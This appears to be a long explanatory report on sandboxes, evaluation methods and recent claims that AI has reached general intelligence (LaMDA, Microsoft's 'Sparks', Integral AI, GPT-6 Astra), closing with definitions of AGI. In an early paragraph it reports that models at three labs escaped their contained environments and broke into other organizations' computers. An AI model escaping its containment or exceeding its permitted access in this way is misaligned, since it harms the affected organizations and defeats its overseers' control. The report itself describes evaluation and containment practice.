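# Have AI systems in contained environments already shown general intelligence, and how far can their users' reports be trusted?

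## Contained environments, general intelligence and user reports

Developers and researchers test much of the most advanced artificial intelligence in contained environments, such as a computer cut off from the internet, a video game, or a trial open to a few approved customers. Some of the people who build or use these systems have concluded that the systems already reason generally, meaning that they can solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that were not in their training data. The evidence includes test scores and users' reports of what they saw.

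The conclusion is hard to check because outsiders often cannot see the evidence and there is no agreed standard for what counts as "general". In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz observes that results from unreleased models and containment experiments remain largely inaccessible outside the laboratories that produce them. Shortly before the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each admitted that models under study had escaped their contained environments and broken into other organizations' computers. Holz points out that outsiders could not have discovered this themselves, and could not reproduce or verify it afterwards.

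A working definition of general intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Definitions vary, as do those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that has this ability at about the human level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Musser also distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their strength, which the public debate tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general even though they were barely articulate. A spectacular result on one kind of task is therefore evidence of strength at that task, but it doesn't show whether the system's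 abilities are broad.

### What a sandbox is, and why evaluators use one

A sandbox is a computer environment in which an AI system can act while its operators block or limit its access to everything outside. It is usually a container or a virtual machine, two ways of running a walled-off computer inside a real one. The system gets some files, some tools (a command line, a programming language, perhaps a browser) and either no network connection or one that reaches only approved addresses. An agent is an AI system that uses tools like these, choosing one step after another until it finishes a job.

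The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds sandboxes and releases the software for free. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts sandbox restrictions along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out into the machine running the sandbox, and network isolation controls what it can reach beyond that machine. A test can be strict on one axis and lax on another, so readers learn little from being told only that a model "ran in a sandbox".

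Evaluators use sandboxes partly for safety, because an agent may run any command it composes. When UK AISI released the toolkit, its main worry was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure. Sandboxes also help evaluators measure performance accurately. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that if an agent can look up the solution, its result no longer shows how it would perform in a realistic setting. Another team can also rebuild the same sandbox and repeat the test.

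### Sealed computers, artificial worlds and restricted models

People use "contained" for at least three arrangements. One is the sealed computer just described, where the tasks resemble office work or programming. In one sandbox, for example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had the company's Claude model write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run), at a cost of roughly $20,000.

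An artificial world is a game or simulation with its own rules, where the only possible actions are the ones it offers. In February 2025 Anthropic livestreamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. The model was stuck at one point for nearly 80 hours, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues that surveys this experiment and one by Carlini.

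Finally, a restricted model is one that only its developer or selected outsiders may use. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI began with about 20 partners, with wider access to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*.

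Restricting access to a model limits who can use it but doesn't necessarily contain it. An approved partner may well connect a restricted model to the open internet, and anyone can put a public model in a sandbox. Outsiders can check a sandbox result from a public model by repeating the test, if they have it, but for a restricted model they have to take the word of the few people with access.

### One test run, step by step

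Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can find a bill that a café paid twice. A run might go like this.

1. The evaluator prepares the task: a folder with 240 invoices and a bank statement, an instruction to find the invoice that the café paid twice and write its number in a file, and the correct answer, which stays outside the sandbox.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, starts a fresh sandbox and copies the folder into it. It then sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools.
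3. The model produces text containing a request to list the files.
4. The harness carries out that command inside the sandbox and passes the resulting list back to the model.
5. The exchange repeats. The model asks for the bank statement, then writes a short script to match payments with invoices. The script crashes on a badly formatted date, the harness returns the error message, and the model corrects the script.
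6. The model has the harness write an invoice number to the file and ends with a message announcing that the work is done.
7. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, compares the number in the file with the correct one and records a 1 or a 0.

The model runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, the harness also runs outside the sandbox, and only the model's commands run inside it.

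Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. Each attempt is a trial, its complete record is the transcript, and the final state of the environment is the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The café grader checks the file, not the closing message. The fresh start in step 2 keeps an agent from examining records left over from earlier trials, which Anthropic found had given Claude an unfair advantage on some internal tests.

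A score depends on both the model and the harness, so it can change even when the model does not. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do, gives a rough idea of how much the harness matters. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. On the same set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under METR's old test software and 78 minutes under Inspect, the new software. Two of the five models compared did significantly better under the old software. With a larger set of tasks, the gap nearly vanished for the three models that METR ran both ways, so this particular change of software had only a small effect.

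### What containment leaves open

Containment limits what a system can affect and observe, but it does not by itself show whether the system's reasoning is general. A bookkeeper's ten-line script for matching amounts would pass the café test in the same sandbox, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

A sandbox can rule out some explanations of an agent's success. Kapoor and colleagues note that when an agent with internet access solves a hard programming task, it may be competent at such tasks or it may have found the solution online, and only in the first case would one expect it to solve a new task. Blocking internet access rules out the second explanation.

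A contained environment does not remove what the model learned in training. If someone had posted the café's folder on the web with the solution, the model might have learned the answer months before the test. Evaluators therefore use held-out tasks, which they keep from the developer and out of the training data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* describe a programme of this kind, planned to begin testing in summer 2026. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. The initial tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST still cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

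### Existence, reliability and generality

Say the model passes the café test. Three claims of very different size could follow.

The smallest is an existence claim, which is that the system did something at least once, such as finding a double payment. One well-documented success is enough to establish it, and such a claim can be useful. Kapoor and colleagues set an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, though a human had to rescue it once and the review form included an invented phone number. They concede that they can't compare agents from a sample of one, but the result led them to alert Apple that automated spam submissions might be close.

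A reliability claim gives the share of attempts in which the model finds the double payment. That share can mislead because the chance of success over several attempts depends on whether one success is enough or all must succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, these are about 98% and about 42%, the second of which comes from an example that Anthropic works through. The first figure matters to a café owner who needs the answer once and can check it, and the second to one who plans to run the model every month without checking.

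An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is on each task. Across a hundred different folders, two models could each succeed on half of all attempts, one by always solving the same fifty folders and always failing on the rest, the other by having an even chance on every folder. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the model's success rate on that task, and averaging the results. The first model would score 1 and the second 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They measured reliability by consistency, by robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and by how well a model's stated confidence predicted its success.

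To claim that a system is general is to claim that it succeeds at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In the café, the model might also have to draw up the staff rota, work out why the coffee machine keeps tripping the fuse, and learn a card game that the owner's daughter made up last week. A perfect record on a thousand folders of invoices would not show that the model has this range.

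Statistics can extend a test result only to similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the test questions are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. If the test uses folders of invoices, the similar questions are more folders of invoices, and an evaluator who wants to know how a system would do at the card game has to test it on something like the card game.

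### User reports and controlled evaluations

Suppose the café owner tries the model at home and it finds the duplicate invoice in two minutes. The owner tells a friend about this and says the model thinks like an accountant. This is a user report, which is a person's account of what an AI system did when they used it, without a planned comparison. The existence claim, that the model found the invoice, may well be true, but the much broader claim that it thinks like an accountant rests on the same two minutes of use.

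User reports can also be unfavourable, and they can come from experts. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that OpenAI's new Astra model did only what he could do alone, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His impression is informed, but it wasn't based on a planned comparison either.

Companies that build agents value such feedback because it reveals problems that nobody anticipated. Anthropic also describes it as "sparse and self-selected" and adds that users rarely explain why something failed. The café case has a sampling problem too, because another owner whose duplicate the model missed may never find out and so can't report it.

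A controlled evaluation fixes the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance and includes a comparison, such as another system, a human group or work without AI. For the invoices, an evaluator might collect folders from sixty cafés, forty with a double payment and twenty without. The clean folders would catch a model that reports a duplicate every time. Bookkeepers would work through the same folders, and the marker would not know which answers came from the model, so that enthusiasm for AI or suspicion of it could not bias the marks. The model would attempt each folder several times, because its output varies from run to run.

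The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and the bodies that evaluate AI for them. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends preregistration, which means that evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. It also recommends splitting the test items, so that evaluators try out prompts and settings on one part, typically 70–80%, and leave the other 20–30% untouched for the final score. A café owner who rewords a request until it works has been adjusting on the test item itself, so the eventual success is a poor guide to how the AI will handle next month's invoices. Where another AI model does the marking, the guidance recommends checking a sample of its marks against human judgement.

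Comparisons between AI systems and people are often weak. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and its worth depends on who the people were and how they worked. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Few evaluators report all of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 states a time limit.

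METR's January 2026 suite had 228 fixed tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human working times for 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The long tasks matter most for assessing the strongest models, but they have the least measured human data for comparison.

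## Who says general intelligence has already appeared, and on what evidence

The best-known claims that AI systems already reason generally came from a long paper of demonstrations, a press release, remarks at a product launch, and people who use the models in their daily work, not from controlled evaluations. A related claim, that a chatbot could feel, came from an engineer's conversations with it. How much weight an outsider should give such claims depends on who used the system, what record they kept, what they compared the system with, and whether anyone else could repeat what they did.

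### Lemoine and LaMDA, 2022

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began chatting with LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational language model. His task was to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. By June 2022 he had told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences.

Sentience is not the same as general intelligence. A mouse probably has feelings but can't learn bookkeeping, and a machine might learn a wide range of tasks without feeling anything. Even if Lemoine was right that LaMDA was sentient, it might still have been very bad at solving unfamiliar problems.

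Lemoine published what he called an interview with LaMDA. He and a collaborator at Google had talked to it over several sessions and edited these into a single conversation. They said they had changed some of their own prompts for readability but none of LaMDA's replies. Readers therefore can't see exactly what LaMDA was replying to, and the wording matters a great deal with a system that learned to continue conversations plausibly. In one question, they assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

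Repeating the interview with the questions slanted the other way would have given a useful comparison. Nitasha Tiku, the *Post*'s reporter, came close to trying this. When she asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. If he was right, LaMDA's answers followed the questioner's expectations, in his transcript as well as in hers.

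Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support the claim. The company dismissed him in July 2022. The public could not repeat the interview because LaMDA was a restricted model.

### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages on OpenAI's GPT-4. They had used an early text-only version while OpenAI was still developing the model. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system.

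The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. They assumed it might include any existing benchmark, so they made up new tasks. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for typesetting diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top. Other demonstrations covered programming, mathematics, medicine, law and reasoning about what people believe, often with answers from the older ChatGPT for comparison.

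The range of tasks is the paper's best evidence of generality. But the researchers chose which demonstrations to print, and for many of them a reader can't tell how often GPT-4 would have succeeded on the same task. The team conceded that its approach was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. It also reported that on 100 problems of the form *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, with single-digit numbers, GPT-4 got only 58% right when it had to answer at once, though it did far better when told to write out the steps. The team also found it poor at tasks that require planning ahead.

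Outsiders could soon try the same prompts on the public GPT-4, but OpenAI had trained that version further than the one in the paper, and the Microsoft team warned that its outputs might differ. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. By then Bubeck had moved to OpenAI, which had begun training models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Current systems can do the arithmetic that GPT-4 got wrong. The paper is now mainly of historical interest. It documents an unusually broad set of abilities for 2023, but it gives no threshold at which "sparks" become general intelligence.

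### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model, 2025

In December 2025 Integral AI, a company founded by the former Google researchers Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in a press release. Unlike many who make such claims, the company gave criteria. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains without an existing dataset or human help, learn without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy to learn a skill than a human would.

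Much of this could be checked, including the part about energy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, assumes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on a later model, that a human brain uses 20 watts. At that rate, a person who learns a skill in ten hours uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours of brain energy, about what a 1,000-watt microwave oven uses in 12 minutes. Counting the whole body would make the energy allowance several times larger, so the company would have to specify whether it meant the brain or the body. It would also need a meter reading for the machine and a practice time for a person learning the same skill, and the announcement contains neither.

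The safety criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because a few demonstrations without an accident are weak evidence of how often rare accidents happen. If a robot completes 30 independent trials without an accident, its true accident rate could still be nearly 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Integral AI reported that robots "were observed acquiring new skills in real-world environments without human supervision". It did not name the skills, or give the number of robots, the number of attempts or the share that failed. It also did not set a minimum number of skills or domains, so it's unclear how broad a system would have to be to qualify. In its summary, the company mentions an interactive sandbox that showcases the model, but doesn't say what a visitor can do there.

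The company cited no independent test. The sandbox could be a good place for one if outsiders could bring their own tasks and record every attempt. With only the press release to go on, readers have to take the company's word even that a robot once learned a new skill unaided. Tarifi himself described the model as "still in its infancy".

### Brockman and the "AGI era", September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A main selling point was its ability to operate a computer much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and added that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI model (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."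 But he also left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

Brockman's remarks were not a measured finding, and he didn't present them as one. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes *The New Stack*'s account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

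Brockman had also used the phrase in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch was announced, saying that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. That uncertainty makes his claim hard to read as a conclusion from Astra's test results, because Astra scored far higher than the previous model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the previous model scored 7.8%, while Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

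OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional work. These results are strong across several kinds of task, but most of the comparisons are with other AI models, and Astra doesn't always score highest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who thinks such an index can identify AGI should therefore conclude that Anthropic's model had the better claim.

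OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval, the company's own benchmark for such work, was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. GDPval would have been the most relevant test for this definition, though its omission doesn't count against Astra's other results.

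The announcement also includes praise from customers who had early access. An executive at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, writes that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He mentions early testing, which may well have been careful, but the announcement includes no numbers from it. OpenAI also chose which customers to quote and had little reason to include unenthusiastic ones.

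Readers can also confuse claims about different models from the same company. The AGI Society points out that, within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but people outside the company could not use the model that produced it.

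Outsiders would have much better access to Astra than they had to LaMDA. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations, but it planned to open it within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers, who could then try it on new tasks. Their results might not match the published figures exactly, because OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort and ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, not in ChatGPT.

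### Huang's endorsement and Altman's doubts about the word

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without Brockman's hedges. On Sunday 6 September he congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote "AGI has arrived", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. His post mentioned the Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 more that were coming, but gave no definition of AGI and no test for it.

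Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, says Huang had already declared AGI twice before. In March, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion and, according to TechSpot, cited the success of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. At other times, Fox Business reports, Huang and Nvidia have defined AGI as passing professional certifications and standardized tests with top-tier scores. A model could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build a billion-dollar company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen.

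Nvidia also stands to gain from the claim. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. The Next Web notes that these interests don't make the claim false. But Huang's endorsement adds little independent evidence, since he cited no results or experience of his own.

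Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had played down the term AGI only days earlier. In an interview for the Sources podcast, Information Age reports, he dismissed it as badly defined and as an "irrelevant marketing term". Sources' *Trailer* announced the episode for 1 September. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he answered, "I don't think it matters". Yet he also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview of Astra for selected customers, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Altman and Brockman may have disagreed less about the model than about whether the label was worth using.

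### Which experts agreed

Few of the independent experts quoted in the coverage accepted the claim. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a research and advisory company, accepts the claim. It accuses the critics of moving the goalposts and argues that several of the ten tasks Marcus has proposed as a test look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus drew up the list with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, and it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester has a point here, because very few people could do that.

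ARC Prize, whose test produced one of Astra's most striking scores, was more cautious about the result than the people who cited it. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they are less open-ended than the real world.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This was a prediction, and he named no such task, though anyone with access to Astra could look for one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. Her objection also applies to confident claims that Astra is *not* AGI.

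Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". He had spent part of the weekend getting GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His story is also a user report. It is fair evidence that an older model needed help with a chore, but it doesn't show how Astra would have done.

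### Practitioners who judge from daily work

People with no product to launch have also declared that AGI is here. *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) makes a good case that it is. Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer who has worked with language models since 2016, asks readers to take the word "general" at face value. Earlier landmark systems each did only one thing, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). Sloan considers language models general because they can do a vast range of things that nobody specifically trained them for, which surprised even their makers.

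Sloan dates the arrival of general intelligence to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published their paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of today's models. The paper claims only that GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with the best specialized models and occasionally better, so Sloan overstates its results when he says it beat specialized models on a wide range of language tasks. His argument can still hold, because it depends on how many things one model could do, not on whether it did them best. He also has no doubt that if those researchers had been shown the models of 2026 back in 2020, they would have called them AGI.

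Sloan acknowledges that the physical world is closed to these models and that they still fail at many tasks on a computer. He distinguishes their "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who may start slowly but eventually succeeds. He still considers the models general, because he thinks a system can be general without being able to do everything. He also acknowledges a strategic motive. If AGI has already arrived, companies can no longer present it as a goal that always needs a bit more money, and everyone can ask what the existing technology is good for.

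Some practitioners set more demanding criteria. They ask whether a system can reason about new problems, make plans, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. A programmer who hands real work to an agent every day has relevant evidence on the first three. The fourth is harder to judge, because no single job includes most human tasks. Today's chatbots also can't do physical tasks such as making a sandwich. A model might be able to if someone connected it to a suitable robot, but that is a prediction until someone tries it.

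One advantage of daily use over a benchmark is that work keeps producing new problems. The model's developer has probably never seen a company's private code or this morning's bug. A programmer who has watched a model fix dozens of such bugs can support many claims that it can do particular tasks. With a log of every attempt, including the failures and the corrections a human had to make, the programmer could also support a claim about how reliably it does that kind of work. But a programmer who says from memory that the model is better than a junior engineer is comparing it with a remembered colleague who had different tasks and different help.

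Selection also affects these impressions. People learn which jobs a model does well and give it more of those, so their success rate can rise even if the model never changes. Those who find it useless may stop using it and have less to report. Sloan warns against trusting insiders merely because they use their own products a lot. He used to work at Twitter, where the staff used the platform heavily but, in his view, still didn't understand how other people used it.

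Even long experience with a model doesn't settle which definition of AGI to use. Sloan and Goertzel, who found no creative spark in Astra, could agree about every task a model has done and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

| Claim | Who used the system | What they claimed | Record | Comparison | What an outsider could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | Lemoine, a Google engineer with internal access | LaMDA is sentient (not a claim of general intelligence) | Edited transcript of several sessions | None | Nothing at the time, as the model was restricted |
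| "Sparks", 2023 | Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 | GPT-4 is an early, incomplete AGI system | Long paper with chosen prompts, outputs and failures | Often the older ChatGPT | The prompts, but on a later version of GPT-4 |
| Integral AI, 2025 | The company's own engineers | The model is "AGI-capable" | Press release without test data | None | Nothing from the press release alone |
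| Brockman, September 2026 | OpenAI staff and early customers | "We are now in the AGI era" is a reasonable view | Remarks to the press, with benchmark results published separately | Mostly other AI models, with people on ARC-AGI-3 | Many of the benchmarks, but he named no test for AGI |
| Huang, September 2026 | He cited no use of his own | "AGI has arrived" | A post on X | None | Nothing, as he gave no test |
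| Practitioners, 2026 | Sloan and others who use the models in their work | AI has become general | Essays and recollections, usually without a log of attempts | Older single-purpose AI, or remembered colleagues | Similar tasks on public models |

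## Definitions of general intelligence and the verdict each gives

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. Some definitions are based on how many things a system can do, and others on how quickly it learns or how it compares with people. Several have no threshold, so researchers can use them to rank systems but not to decide whether one is AGI.

The history of the term doesn't settle the question. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel adopted it as the title of a book. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the book described AGI systems as having some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and as able to learn to solve problems they didn't know about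 when they were created. The early idea included both learning and autonomy, but several later definitions leave out autonomy.

### Legg and Hutter: reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. They turn this into a formula for a score, Υ (upsilon):

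Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

- π is the agent. Given the history of its observations, actions and rewards, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a sandbox task. Given the same history, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.
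- *E* is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion.

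Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favours the simpler pattern will do better on average under this weighting.

The formula measures breadth far more than strength, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. It would earn nearly all the available reward in chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations.

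Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding *K*(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, but some of the shorter candidates may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. A tester can still approximate the score by sampling environments. The AGI Society lists one such proposal, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can accommodate agents of different speeds.

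An approximation depends partly on the choice of reference computer, though, because *K* is defined relative to one. Switching to another can change *K* by up to a fixed number of bits. If that number is 20, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents in a finite test.

In *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, which makes the choice of tasks explicit. This is close to Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the evaluator chooses the weights. They also warn against relying on the average alone, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They would therefore plot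 success against difficulty.

### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, whose ideas underlie the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize. He argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks without being able to generalize.

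Two newcomers to the card game that the café owner's daughter made up might come to play equally well, one after three hands and the other after forty. If they began with the same knowledge, Chollet would credit the faster learner with more intelligence, although a test of their final skill would show no difference.

This definition is hard to apply to a language model because the tester has to account for its training. A model that learns the card game in three hands may have read the rules of thousands of others. Unfamiliar games reduce this problem, so Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant. But Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and not the many other aspects of AGI.

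### Google DeepMind: levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework rates performance and breadth separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better performance than any human. AlphaGo counts as a "Virtuoso" but narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 reached the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

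"Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people mean by AGI, according to a workshop talk summarized in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024). The level is demanding because it compares a system with skilled adults. To reach the 50th percentile in Japanese translation, a system would have to match the median translator, whereas beating the median adult would be trivial because most adults don't know any Japanese.

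Burnell and colleagues' 2026 paper, also from Google DeepMind, describes how to make such comparisons. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Evaluators would test each faculty with several kinds of held-out task, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would give the system's percentile in each faculty.

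On this approach, a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, however good the rest of its profile is. The paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing tests are good enough to produce profiles of real systems. They find large gaps in the tests' coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

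They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and testers can't easily separate them. They admit that this makes the measured intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten domains, one score

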